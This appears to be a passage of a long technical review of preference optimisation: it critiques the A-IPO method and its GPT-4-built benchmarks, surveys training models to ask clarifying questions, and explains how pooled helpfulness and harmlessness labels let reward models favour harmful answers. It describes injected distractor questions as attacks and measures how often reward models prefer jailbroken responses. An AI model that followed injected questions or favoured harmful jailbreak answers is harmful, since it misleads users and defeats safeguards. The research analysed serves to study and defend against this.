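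Another theorem states that a reward model with access to the intent can fit the preferences at least as well as one without it. This is true of any extra input, since the model could ignore it. A-IPO computes the intent from the prompt and a fixed copy of Wikipedia, so a sufficiently capable policy with the same reference material could infer the same intent and would fit the preferences equally well without being given it. A small policy may still benefit, because the intent module does some of the processing for it.

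A-IPO also minimises its loss over the module's distribution q, which favours whichever intent makes the loss smallest. This undermines the paper's argument about robustness, in which Wang and colleagues cite the same step as the reason A-IPO is close to a method that minimises the worst-case loss. If one intent gave a loss of 0.2 and another 1.5, A-IPO would choose the first, whereas a worst-case method would train on the second.

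### A bonus weakens the push on the policy

In the published loss, the similarity term is outside the logistic function. The two responses come from the dataset, so for a given intent, their similarities to it don't depend on the policy's weights. The term's derivative with respect to those weights is therefore zero, and it lowers the reported loss without training the policy to respond differently.

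In the derivation, the bonus starts inside the logistic function but appears outside it one line later, where it can push a "probability" above 1. The resulting formula is also not a valid lower bound. With a margin of 0, a bonus of 0.3 and no KL penalty, the log-probability of the label is log σ(0.3) = −0.55, but the supposed lower bound is higher, at −0.69 + 0.3 = −0.39.

Putting the bonus back inside the sigmoid would make it affect the policy, but unhelpfully. DPO's gradient weight would become σ(−m − b). At a margin m of 0, a bonus b of 0.3 reduces the weight from 0.50 to 0.43, because the bonus already accounts for part of the preference. DPO would also train the policy towards a smaller margin. If 70% of labels favour one response, the bonus lowers the target from log(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, to 0.55.

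Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use the opposite sign. Their loss is

−log σ( m − Δ )

where the offset Δ is larger for stronger preferences. The policy now has to achieve a margin of Δ before the formula gives the observed label a probability of even 50%.

| Version of the loss | Gradient weight at margin 0 | Final margin if 70% of labels agree |
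|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| A-IPO as published, bonus outside | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Bonus of 0.3 inside | 0.43 | 0.55 |
| Offset of 0.3 inside | 0.57 | 1.15 |

These differences are larger than they look because, with β = 0.1, a change of 0.3 in the margin changes the policy's shift in the odds between the two responses by a factor of exp(3), or about 20.

The same point follows from the formula for the best policy. The best policy for any reward R has an implicit reward r̂ equal to R, up to a constant for each prompt. If the policy should pursue both the annotators' reward r and similarity to the intent, then R = r + λ sim. This gives r = r̂ − λ sim plus a constant, so the similarity difference has to enter the loss with a minus sign. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this construction to train policies for two goals at once, such as helpfulness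 and harmlessness. In its tests, the method matched or beat RLHF with combined rewards, using about a third of the computing resources.

Wang and colleagues use a plus sign, and the proof of their first theorem defines the policy accordingly. This policy is optimal for r − λ sim, so it would favour responses that match the intent less well than the ones the annotators prefer.

An experiment on length rather than intent shows that the sign of the added term matters in practice. DPO tends to produce long answers. In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found that on two standard datasets its answers were on average twice as long as those in the training data, even though the preferred responses there were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. To shorten the answers, they added a term inside the logistic function that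 is positive when the preferred response is longer. This reduced the influence of such pairs on the policy, and the answers stayed much closer to their original length. A bonus for matching the intent, added in the same place, should likewise make the policy learn less about matching the intent.

### How offsets perform

The offset is useful only if a developer knows how strong each preference is. Amini and colleagues calculated this strength from scores, using classifiers for sentiment and toxicity and human ratings for summaries. In their main experiments, the offset Δ is the logarithm of the score difference. A difference of 6 on a seven-point scale gives an offset of 1.8, a difference of 1 gives no offset, and a difference of 0.5 gives −0.7. The method therefore requires a larger margin than DPO for strong preferences and a smaller one for very slight preferences.

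They first trained GPT-2 Large to write positive film reviews. With 5,000 preference pairs, for every DPO model there was a model trained with an offset that did at least as well on both sentiment and closeness to the reference model. In a test of a 2.7-billion-parameter model on toxic prompts, DPO hardly reduced toxicity with 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, while the offset version cut it almost in half. With 10,000 pairs, DPO nearly matched the offset version. The gain on summaries was smaller. On 100 test prompts, GPT-4 preferred the offset model's summaries to DPO's between 48% and 62% of the time across five randomness settings.

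Several later methods also set target margins. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) gives a general formula that subtracts the target margin inside the logistic function, and *AMaPO* (Deng, Feng and Lei) adds an adaptive margin. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) replaces scores with a second kind of label, for which annotators compare two preference pairs and say which preference is stronger. The margin on the weaker pair is then the minimum for the margin on the stronger pair. The method holds this minimum fixed during each update because otherwise the update could lower the loss by reducing the minimum.

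### Could the similarity term work through the intent module?

Although the similarity term gives the policy no gradient, it does depend on the intent, and the module that chooses the intent has weights of its own. Suppose someone asks what to cook for a family dinner, and the module is undecided between "halal food" and "quick meals". The preferred response matches the first intent better than the rejected response does, by 0.4, and matches the second worse, by 0.2. If p is the probability of "halal food", the average similarity difference is

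0.4p − 0.2(1 − p) = 0.6p − 0.2

Raising p lowers the loss, so the module would learn to choose intents that distinguish good responses from bad ones, which would be more useful to the policy. This would help with new prompts only if the same clues indicated the same intents in those prompts.

The paper does not establish that training worked this way. Wang and colleagues describe updating the module and the policy together on the full loss, but when they describe their experiments, they say that the classification loss and the KL penalty update the module. If so, the similarity term would have almost nothing to update, except perhaps the table of vectors that represents the intents.

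Yet removing the term lowered all 26 scores in the paper's ablation, some by a lot. The term may have affected the scores through the module, or the program may have differed from the published formula. Wang and colleagues describe their settings and print their prompts, but they do not mention releasing their code, which would be needed to settle the question.

As further evidence, they graph reward margins during training. The margin is higher with the similarity term than without it on both language models. But they calculate the margin from a reward that includes the term itself, so two identical policies would produce the same kind of gap whenever the preferred responses matched the intent better.

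### Benchmarks written and judged by GPT-4

Wang and colleagues built three datasets for their tests.

Real-pref contains 7,303 items about religion, food, health, regional customs, language and music, with 231 categories of intent. For each item, the researchers gave GPT-4 a domain and an intent and asked for a question containing clues to the intent, a response that respects it, and a response that ignores or contradicts it. Human annotators checked the results. The researchers wanted to represent cultural preferences that DPO might overlook, but the preferences are GPT-4's predictions of what members of each community would want, not choices those people made.

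This recipe also favours A-IPO, because the better response is by definition the one that matches the intent, and the prompt is designed to reveal that intent. According to GPT-4, the module inferred the intent correctly for 92.2% of Real-pref items, with little variation between religion (90.2%) and music (94.0%). This shows that a classifier can recover a category that GPT-4 used to write a prompt. Real users do not start from a list of 231 categories, and some write prompts with no clues to their intent.

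Attack-pref contains 6,758 items based on MKQA, a multilingual collection of factual questions. Wang and colleagues describe the attacks in Attack-pref as injected questions, misleading context and ambiguous wording, but their published instructions to GPT-4 cover only injected questions. GPT-4 rewrites a question without changing its meaning, answers it, and then invents an unrelated, whimsical second question with its own answer. One example in the paper asks whether a number is even and then whether elephants fly. The rejected response is a corrupted version of the correct one.

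A model defends successfully if GPT-4 judges that it answered the main question and ignored the other. This tests resistance to distraction, which is much narrower than resistance to jailbreaks or planted commands. Ignoring the other question may not be right either, since a user who types two questions may want both answered.

The third dataset, GlobalOpinionQA-Ext, comes from opinion-poll questions put to people in the United States. The language model DeepSeek-V3 turned the answer options into conversational responses. For each question, the preferred response is the most popular answer, and the rejected response is chosen at random from the others. A high score therefore means agreeing with the most common American answer. The dataset cannot show that A-IPO serves minorities better than DPO, although that is one of A-IPO's main aims.

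GPT-4 also judged most of the results. The win rate is the share of test items for which it preferred a model's response to the one in the dataset. On Real-pref, GPT-2 Large had a win rate of 43.3% before any fine-tuning. It is a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, so it should seldom write better answers than GPT-4. Either the judge was unreliable or the comparison was not quite as described. Randomising the order of the responses would have removed one source of bias. Park and colleagues did this when they used GPT-4 as a judge, but Wang and colleagues do not mention it.

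### Results against DPO and GDPO

The other language model in the tests was Pythia-2.8B, from 2023. Both are far weaker than current models. The table gives win rates, and for Attack-pref the percentage of successful defences. "Base" is the model before fine-tuning, and "imitation" is supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, which also produced the reference model:

| Test and model | Base | Imitation | DPO | GDPO | A-IPO |
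|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-pref, GPT-2 Large | 43.3 | 56.1 | 58.6 | 61.8 | 68.1 |
| Real-pref, Pythia | 29.7 | 38.6 | 31.9 | 38.9 | 41.6 |
| Attack-pref defence, GPT-2 Large | 17.8 | 58.0 | 66.8 | 68.1 | 73.5 |
| Attack-pref defence, Pythia | 19.4 | 58.8 | 41.1 | 60.3 | 71.6 |
| Opinion polls, GPT-2 Large | 41.3 | 36.8 | 48.8 | 49.3 | 53.2 |
| Opinion polls, Pythia | 25.4 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 45.3 | 47.4 |

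Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that A-IPO improves on the base model by up to 24.8 points in win rate on Real-pref and 52.2 points in defence success on Attack-pref. The abstract's other three figures also compare A-IPO with the base model. Compared with GDPO, A-IPO raised the win rate on Real-pref by 6.3 points for GPT-2 Large and 2.7 for Pythia, and defence success by 5.4 and 11.3 points respectively.

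The gain of 2.7 points could easily be luck, but the gains of 5.4 and 6.3 are probably not, and the gain of 11.3 almost certainly is not. Real-pref has 731 test items and Attack-pref 676, so the difference between two scores has a standard error of about 2.5 points if the scores are independent. The true error may be smaller because the methods are compared on the same items. But Wang and colleagues report no repeated training runs, so we can't tell how much the scores would change with a different random start.

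One measure uses a small language model instead of GPT-4 as a judge. The model converts each response and the dataset's preferred response into vectors, which are scored by the cosine of the angle between them. A-IPO beat GDPO on this measure too, by 1.0 to 4.8 points. However, GPT-4 wrote the preferred responses in Real-pref, so scores there partly reflect how much a response sounds like GPT-4.

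On Attack-pref, GPT-4 also judged whether each response expressed the right intent, and GPT-2 Large effectively tied, scoring 41.0% with A-IPO and 41.1% with DPO. This suggests that A-IPO's better defence score on the same items did not come from expressing the intent more often.

### How much of the gain comes from inferred intent?

To measure the module's contribution, Wang and colleagues replaced its inferences with one average intent for every prompt. A constant cannot tell the policy anything about the prompt in front of it. In a second variant, they kept the inferred intent and removed the similarity term:

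| Test and model | DPO | Same intent for all | No similarity term | Full A-IPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-pref, GPT-2 Large | 58.6 | 58.4 | 62.1 | 68.1 |
| Real-pref, Pythia | 31.9 | 38.7 | 40.2 | 41.6 |
| Attack-pref defence, GPT-2 Large | 66.8 | 64.9 | 69.3 | 73.5 |
| Attack-pref defence, Pythia | 41.1 | 64.2 | 68.7 | 71.6 |
| Opinion polls, GPT-2 Large | 48.8 | 47.6 | 49.8 | 53.2 |
| Opinion polls, Pythia | 44.2 | 42.8 | 45.3 | 47.4 |

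The largest gain over DPO is in Pythia's defence score, which rises by 30.5 points. The version that uses the same intent for every prompt gains 23.1 points. Inferring each prompt's intent adds the other 7.4, about a quarter of the total.

Much of the rest seems to reflect a poor result for DPO. Pythia defended successfully 58.8% of the time after imitation training, but only 41.1% after DPO, which started from that same model. DPO also lowered Pythia's win rate on Real-pref from 38.6% to 31.9%. GPT-2 Large showed no such drop on either test. All the methods shared general training settings, which may not have suited DPO on Pythia. The researchers also tuned A-IPO's λ and γ on validation data, and DPO has no equivalent settings.

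With GPT-2 Large, by contrast, the constant-intent version does slightly worse than DPO on all three tests, so A-IPO's whole advantage depends on having an intent for each prompt. Comparing the full method with the constant-intent version avoids the weak DPO baseline. The gains from inferred intent, with GPT-2 Large listed first, are then 8.6 and 7.4 points in defence success, 9.7 and 2.9 in win rate on Real-pref, and 5.6 and 4.6 on the opinion polls. All but the 2.9-point gain are larger than sampling error would usually produce. Some of each gain may come from the similarity term, which can do little to match responses to a prompt's intent when the intent never changes.

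The paper also reports an intention-consistency score, defined as the share of the module's predictions that GPT-4 accepts. On Real-pref with Pythia, removing the similarity term lowers this score from 87.5% to 67.8%. But DPO scores 63.7% even though it has no module, and the version with one average intent for everything scores 63.6%, even though a single intent could not correctly describe most of the items in a dataset with 231 categories. The score must have measured something else in those cases, so we can learn little from it about how A-IPO works, including whether the similarity term trains the module.

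Each training example also includes the decomposed prompt and the retrieved facts, but the paper does not specify whether its policy or the DPO policy received them as input. Splitting a prompt into its parts might by itself help a small model separate the main question from a distraction. A fairer test of the module would give every policy the same text and change only the intent vector.

### When two users type the same words

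Any intent inferred from the prompt alone is the same for everyone who types that prompt. If half the people who ask how long to boil an egg want it soft and half want it hard, the module can at best learn that both are equally likely, not which one a particular person wants.

Averaging may make matters worse. The appendix describes z as a projection of the module's whole distribution, which suggests that z is a probability-weighted average of the intents' vectors. For the egg, z would then lie halfway between "soft" and "hard". The policy might treat this as a sign of uncertainty and cover both cases, or it might recommend a boiling time that suits neither group, whereas choosing one intent at random would at least suit one of them.

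This situation mostly does not arise in Real-pref because GPT-4 wrote clues to the intent into every question, so users with different intents have different prompts. On such data, A-IPO detects clues that are already in the prompt, and a larger language model may detect most of them without a separate module. The tests do not include a larger model, so it is unclear whether the gains would persist with a stronger policy.

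Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the module may not generalise well to highly ambiguous or underspecified prompts. Knowing the intent would help most with those prompts, but when the wording leaves the intent open, the missing information has to come from outside the prompt. Wang and colleagues also note that the extra computation may limit the method in large or real-time applications.

### Inferring religion from a name

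Wang and colleagues present the question about Ali Khalid as a case where DPO fails because it cannot infer the cultural context and defaults to the majority's preferences. They imply that the name suggests a Muslim man and that, because many Muslims do not drink alcohol, some other drink is a more likely cause.

Their own instructions to the language model do not allow this conclusion. At one stage, the model lists possible religious and cultural clues in the name. Later instructions tell it to mark such guesses as uncertain, not to assert anyone's religion or behaviour from a name or region alone, and to put medical evidence before cultural assumptions when explaining a disease. A model that followed these rules could mention that the answer depends on whether Ali Khalid drinks alcohol, but it could not use the name to rule alcohol out.

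Weak evidence can be worth using in a limited way. If a name makes one reading somewhat more likely, a system that ignores it will make more mistakes on average, and many of those mistakes may affect people whose customs differ from the majority's. But people called Ali Khalid may belong to any religion or none, and some Muslims drink. An unneeded halal suggestion does little harm in a question about recipes, whereas an error here could divert attention from the real cause of an illness. The classifier cannot weigh these harms because it learns only to predict the most probable label.

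The example also presents a missing fact as an intent. The user may be a doctor, a relative or Ali Khalid himself, but in each case the user is asking for the probable cause of the disease. The missing fact is what the patient drank. Even a perfect account of the user's intent would not supply it, and the patient's religion is not part of that intent.

In their ethics statement, Wang and colleagues warn that mistaken inferences could reinforce stereotypes or misrepresent what individuals believe. They add that intent-driven generation could help people manipulate opinion or get around content safeguards. Their tests don't measure how often A-IPO wrongly assumes something about someone's identity. For Real-pref, GPT-4 deliberately put cultural clues into the prompts, and acting on a clue usually earns a higher score. A test for stereotyping would need prompts in which the same clues are misleading.

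## When should a model ask what an ambiguous prompt means?

A model should ask when a wrong guess would, on average, be worse for the user than having to answer a question, and when it can't easily cover the likely readings in one response. Training on ordinary preference labels does little to encourage such questions, because annotators usually judge a question before anyone has answered it. Several newer methods instead train on how the conversation turns out. These methods produce more useful questions, but there is less evidence that they teach a model when to ask.

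### What a question is worth

Suppose that 60% of people who ask how long to boil an egg want it soft and 40% want it hard. Let the right answer be worth 1 and the answer to the other reading 0. Write c for what it costs the user to answer a question, and d for the cost of reading a response that covers both cases:

| Response | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess "soft" | 0.6 |
| Cover both readings | 1 − d |
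| Ask, then answer | 1 − c |

Asking is better than guessing when c is below 0.4, and better than covering both readings when c is below d. For the egg, d is close to zero because two boiling times fit in one sentence, so the model should give both. If a wedding speech could be funny or solemn, covering both readings means the user has to read two speeches. If d is 0.3 in that case, asking is best when c is below 0.3. An assistant booking a flight can't cover both readings, so it should ask when c is below 0.4.

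M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define the value of a question for any number of readings:

average over possible replies of (best expected result after the reply) − best expected result now

In the example this is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The limit changes with the circumstances:

- If the model gives the right answer only 80% of the time after hearing the reply, the limit falls to 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.
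- If a wrong answer does harm worth 1 instead of merely being useless, guessing is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, and the limit rises to 0.8.
- If the user notices a wrong guess and can correct it at a cost of k, guessing is worth 1 − 0.4k, and asking pays only when c is below 0.4k. When a correction costs the same as answering a question, guessing is always better.
- If the user's past choices suggest a 95% chance of "soft", the limit falls to 0.05.

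All of this assumes that both readings are honest. A possible harmful intent calls for a different calculation.

### Why ordinary labels reward guessing

Annotators normally compare two candidates for the model's next turn. If each annotator has one reading of the egg question in mind, those who want a soft egg prefer the soft-egg answer to a clarifying question, and the others prefer the clarifying question. The soft-egg answer then gets 60% of the labels, and its reward is higher by log(0.6 / 0.4), or 0.41. With β = 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of guessing instead of asking by about 58, although asking would have given everyone the right answer.

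Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, suspect that this is why models seldom ask. Another reason could be that training text contains few conversations with clarifying questions, as Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022) suggested in *CLAM*.

Kuhn and colleagues also showed that a model can fail to ask about ambiguity even when it is able to detect it. They gave a GPT-3 model a few labelled examples, had it estimate the probability that a new question was ambiguous, and prompted it to ask only when that probability was high. Their test set paired 200 clear trivia questions with vague versions, such as "Where in England was she born?" The model answered 34% of all the questions correctly by default and 55% with this procedure. Always asking scored 53.5% when there was no penalty for needless questions. When each needless question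 deducted a fifth of the credit for a correct answer, always asking scored 48% and selective asking scored 54%. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that language models still recognise ambiguity but rarely ask about it.

### Judging a question by the answers it leads to

Zhang, Knox and Choi's remedy is to label responses after one more exchange, which they call double-turn preferences. They used simulated users for this:

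1. Take a question for which different human annotators gave different correct answers, and treat each answer as what one simulated user wants.
2. Have the model propose six clarifying questions and one direct answer.
3. Let a second model, which knows what each user wants, reply to every clarifying question on that user's behalf.
4. Have the model answer each user, and score each of the seven original responses by the share of users who end up with the answer they wanted.
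5. Turn the scores into preference pairs for DPO. If a question and a direct answer tie, the direct answer wins.

In the egg example, "Soft or hard?" would score 1 and the direct answer "six minutes" would score 0.5. "How big is the egg?" might also score 0.5, if the model went on to give both users the soft-boiled time. The pairs would teach the model to rank the useful question first, the direct answer second and the useless question last.

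The training data came from NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries, and AmbigQA, which adds answers for other readings of some of them. The test set had 788 unambiguous and 1,172 ambiguous questions. The table gives the F1 score, which compares the answers that the simulated users received with the accepted ones:

| System | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers directly | 21.1 | 24.8 | 21.1 |
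| Always asks, imitating GPT-4's questions | 25.9 | 31.5 | 28.8 |
| Always asks, DPO with a single-turn reward model | 28.3 | 30.9 | 29.5 |
| Always asks, DPO with double-turn preferences | 32.8 | 36.5 | 33.9 |
| Chooses whether to ask, DPO with double-turn preferences | 24.3 | 29.1 | 24.6 |

Double-turn preferences beat the single-turn reward model by 4.4 to 5.6 points. Both methods ranked the same candidate questions, so the gain came from the labels.

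However, every model gained more on unambiguous questions (about 7 points) than on ambiguous ones (2.5 to 5 points). Zhang, Knox and Choi conclude that clarifying questions help models find correct answers in general. Another explanation is that the simulated user, unlike a real person asking a factual question, already knows the answer and may give hints. The evaluation rejects replies that contain the answer itself, but subtler clues can get through, and DPO would reward questions that draw them out.

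### Learning when not to ask

The model that could choose asked a question 56% to 61% of the time. To see whether it chose well, the researchers compared the Llama 2 version with random choices made at the same rate and with a separately trained classifier:

| Measure | Random | Classifier | Double-turn model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with human labels of ambiguity | 52.1% | 59.0% | 53.7% |
| Answers directly when the question is clear and it knows the answer | 55.4% | 57.7% | 61.9% |
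| Answer F1 | 23.4 | 23.9 | 24.3 |

The model learned something about when it could answer without clarification, but almost nothing about which questions people find ambiguous. This is partly by design, because a clarifying question scores well for leading to a better answer, not simply for addressing an ambiguity.

The scoring also differs from the calculation for the egg. Each distinct answer counts as one user, so a reading that 5% of people intend matters as much as one that 95% intend. The penalty for asking a question only breaks ties, so a question is preferred if it raises the score at all. A developer could correct both by weighting the simulated users by how common their readings are and subtracting c from the score of every question.

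### Questions that make a good answer more likely

Andukuri, Fränken and colleagues (2024), in *STaR-GATE*, studied open-ended requests with no single correct answer, such as how to prepare for a job interview. They used GPT-4 to write 110 fictional personas and an ideal response for each combination of persona and task, about 25,500 in all. The model being trained, Mistral 7B, was given only the task. In each of ten conversations, it asked up to three questions of another model playing the persona. The researchers kept the conversation that made the ideal response most probable, fine-tuned the model on it, and repeated the process.

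After two rounds, GPT-4 chose the trained model's responses over the original model's on 72% of tasks. When two weaker models played the personas, that figure peaked at 65% with one and 62% with the other, so some of the trained model's skill was specific to the model it trained with.

The trained model improved partly by asking better questions, but much of the gain came from learning to use the replies. When the trained model asked the questions and the original model wrote the responses, those responses won at most 57% of the time. Training on the questions alone made results worse, because the model lost the ability to answer and kept asking. *Clarification Is Not Enough* (2026) also identifies answering after clarification as the remaining bottleneck.

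The ideal responses may also reward irrelevant questions. One persona is an astrophysicist who receives letters from a stranger, and the ideal interview advice for her compares unexpected interview questions to those letters. A model that learned about the letters by asking her a question would make this response more probable without helping her prepare.

STaR-GATE trains the model to imitate its best conversations and uses no losing responses. It also doesn't teach the model whether to ask a clarifying question.

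### Pairs that contrast asking with answering

Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training (ACT) uses preference pairs that contrast asking a clarifying question with answering. In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) start from conversations in which each assistant turn does one or the other. The original turn is the preferred response, and a language model writes a rejected response that does the opposite. For example, if the human assistant asked which year the user meant, the rejected response is an answer based on a guessed year.

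During training, the model also writes its own response. If it answers when it should have asked, or the reverse, its response becomes the new loser. If it chooses correctly, a simulated user continues the conversation to the end. The whole conversation then becomes the winner if the final answer is good enough and the loser if it is not. The model is then updated with ordinary DPO.

The researchers trained Zephyr 7B, a small open model, on three tasks. The results below are for PACIFIC, which consists of questions about financial tables. "Choice" is a score for deciding between asking and answering, averaged over the two actions so that always answering earns little credit. "Final answer" is the quality of answers given after a clarifying question:

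| Training | Choice, 50 conversations | Final answer, 50 | Choice, 250 conversations | Final answer, 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 69.0 | 43.5 | 86.9 | 56.7 |
| DPO | 59.4 | 35.6 | 87.7 | 57.4 |
| ACT | 82.2 | 57.2 | 89.6 | 62.0 |

ACT helps most when data are scarce. The DPO baseline used pairs in which a stronger model's response was preferred to a weaker model's, so the pairs did not isolate the choice between asking and answering. Plain DPO on ACT's contrasting pairs scored 74.8 on this choice with 50 conversations, about two-thirds of the way from the baseline's score to full ACT's. Simulating the rest of the conversation hardly affected the choice but raised the final-answer score from 50.1 to 57.2.

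Learning when to ask was harder on Abg-CoQA, a reading-comprehension task. With 250 conversations, DPO made the right choice 88.0% of the time, but its averaged score was only 46.8, the same as a model would get by always taking the same action. ACT scored 53.3. Chen, Sun and colleagues caution that their method treats each dataset's labels for when to ask as objective, although such labels are often noisy.

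### Rewarding the whole conversation

More recent methods use reinforcement learning on simulated conversations. *CollabLLM* (2025) rewards each response for its estimated contribution to the rest of the conversation. In a study with 201 people, it raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%. *SpeakRL* (2025) adds rewards for when and what to ask. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) rewards each question separately for the information it gains, since one score for a whole conversation doesn't show which question helped.

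M R and colleagues tested this kind of training on image generation. They took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed between one and fifteen details, and had a language model rewrite the rest as a short request. A simulated user knew the full description but revealed only what the assistant asked about. The assistant, Qwen3-8B, then wrote its own description. Its reward was the share of the missing details it recovered.

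When allowed one question per missing detail, the trained assistant recovered 78% of the details, compared with 28% for the untrained one. When neither could ask questions, both recovered about 14%, so training had improved the assistant's questions rather than its guesses. The training did not cover when to stop asking, and when the trained assistant decided this for itself, it stopped too early and recovered fewer details.

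The researchers then ran a preregistered test with 76 people, who each tried to get the system to reproduce photographs. Both assistants kept asking until the person chose to stop or had answered 15 questions:

| Average per round | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Time | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
| Words in the questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Gain in the image's similarity to the photograph | 0.0085 | 0.0160 |

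The trained assistant asked fewer but longer questions, took less time and came closer to the photograph. This is good evidence that training against simulated users can carry over to people. But the study compared good questions with poor ones and didn't test whether asking is better than answering straight away. Participants could also look at the photograph throughout, whereas many users don't know exactly what they want.

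### Recent models guess, and over-ask when told not to

In November 2026, Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and two open models on ambiguous factual questions, database queries and requests for charts. A simulated user corrected wrong assumptions and answered relevant questions. Given no instructions about ambiguity, all four usually tried to answer at once. The researchers then gave GPT-5.4 different instructions. These are its results on the factual questions, with averages per conversation:

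| Instruction | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions (weighted) | Conversations with none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask if the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Optimised instructions | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

Telling the model to ask prevented most of the wrong assumptions, but it more than doubled the length of the conversations and filled them with useless questions. Accuracy fell slightly, from 63.5% to 59.8%. But on the chart requests, the same instruction raised the share of trouble-free conversations from 19.9% to 29.6%. A coding agent wrote the optimised instructions after reviewing 600 of GPT-5.4's conversations for recurring mistakes. Those conversations came from the same three benchmarks, so the improvement may be smaller on other tasks.

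In the last column, a relevant question carries no penalty and a wrong assumption counts as a failure, even if the user could correct it in a few words. This scoring therefore favours asking more than the egg calculation does. In RegretBench, a test from *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), the model earns 1 for identifying the user's intent, but loses a little for every token it writes and more for questions that achieve nothing. Ta and colleagues found that models with similar accuracy could differ substantially in how efficiently they identified the intent and in when they stopped asking.

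### Do questions annoy people?

Studies with real users suggest that whether clarifying questions interrupt and delay people depends mostly on the questions. M R's participants spent less time with the assistant that asked better ones. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half of them first answered two clarifying questions, and they were more satisfied and felt better understood than those who got a recommendation straight away. But the researchers had screened the questions for relevance and paid the participants, who may have been more patient than people in a hurry.

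Asking questions also had a less obvious drawback in the same experiment. Two of the three recommendations each person received broke a stated requirement. People who had answered questions spent less time checking, asked for fewer changes and accepted more of the faulty recommendations. They were especially likely to miss a fault close to something the assistant had asked about. For instance, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install the lock personally, then recommend one that fit the answer but missed the one-week deadline. The recommendations also matched the users' replies, so the better fit may explain some of the reduced checking.

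This effect should count against asking a question. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20% of answers contain an error that does 1 unit of harm if the user misses it, and that asking lowers the chance that the user catches it from 50% to 30%. Asking adds 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 units of expected harm per answer, however little effort the user needs to reply.

### "A bit more formal"

Some requests are vague in a way that a single question can't settle. Making a letter "a bit more formal" could mean removing contractions, cutting a joke or changing the greeting, and the user may not know which until they see the result. In *Let Me Clarify*, Holter, Sevastjanova and colleagues (2026) call qualities like formality soft attributes, and define softness as how far a description allows several valid interpretations.

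One way to estimate a description's softness is to have a language model write ten ways of applying it and measure how much they differ in meaning. The result is an effective number of readings, from 1 if all ten are the same to 10 if they have nothing in common. Five copies each of two unrelated readings would count as 2. For 50 descriptions of essay qualities, the estimates correlated at 0.74 with people's ratings of softness.

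Their system, AttriFy, rescales this number from 0 to 100. At 65 or above, it asks a question before proposing anything. Between 30 and 65, it proposes a way to measure the quality and then asks. At 30 or below, it makes a proposal and invites further suggestions. Softness doesn't measure how likely each reading is or how much a mistake would matter, so these thresholds only roughly approximate the value of asking.

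In a test with 32 people who were defining what makes a good essay, AttriFy did no better than a chatbot that made proposals at every step. The two did not differ significantly in how well people felt they could express themselves or in how much effort it took. Sixteen people preferred the chatbot and twelve preferred AttriFy, but most chose whichever they had used second. Some found the questions irritating, and one complained that AttriFy "could not move past" an issue that didn't interest them.

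Further conversation didn't reliably narrow the meaning either. Estimated softness rose after 46% of replies and fell after 48%, partly because people thought of new requirements as they talked. When the user can judge a draft at a glance, correcting it takes little effort. The calculation used for the egg then favours making the letter slightly more formal and letting the user react.

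## Why can mixed preference data make a reward model favour harmful answers?

A reward model can favour harmful answers when some annotators chose the more helpful of two responses, others chose the more harmless one, and nobody recorded which standard each annotator used. A model trained on all their labels has to fit both standards into one score, so a harmful answer can outscore a refusal by being very helpful. Distributional preference learning (DPL) gives each response a range of scores instead. In a 2023 experiment, judging responses by the bottom of that range nearly halved the share of jailbreak prompts for which the harmful answer ranked higher. The same rule penalises harmless answers on which people disagree.

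### How the harmful answer wins

HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, mixes two standards. Annotators chose the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. If a developer pools the halves without marking which standard each label reflects, the standard becomes hidden context, meaning that it affects the labels but is missing from the reward model's input.

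Suppose a prompt has two candidate responses, a detailed harmful answer and a refusal. Suppose also that annotators judging helpfulness pick the harmful answer 95% of the time, and those judging harmlessness pick it 15% of the time because they sometimes miss the harm. If the data contains equal numbers of helpfulness and harmlessness labels, the harmful answer wins 55% of comparisons, so the reward model scores it higher by log(0.55 / 0.45), or 0.20. With β = 0.1, the best policy then multiplies the odds of giving the harmful answer by about seven.

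Siththaranjan and colleagues cite earlier research showing that many jailbreaks set helpfulness against harmlessness. To test whether pooled labels make jailbreaking easier, they collected ChatGPT's and Claude's answers to jailbreak prompts. They kept the 187 prompts that one chatbot had answered safely and the other had not. A reward model's jailbreak rate is the share of these prompts for which it scores the harmful answer higher than the safe one.

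A standard reward model trained only on helpfulness labels had a jailbreak rate of 52.4%. Training only on harmlessness labels cut the rate to 3.7%, but that model did no better than chance at picking which of two ordinary responses people found more helpful. The model trained on both kinds of labels had a jailbreak rate of 25.1% and picked the more helpful response 68.2% of the time.

### A distribution instead of a score

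DPL comes in two forms. The mean-and-variance form gives each response a a normal distribution with mean μ(a) and standard deviation σ(a). The categorical form spreads probability over ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1. In the first form, the loss for a pair in which a beat b is

−log Φ( (μ(a) − μ(b)) / √( σ(a)² + σ(b)² ) )

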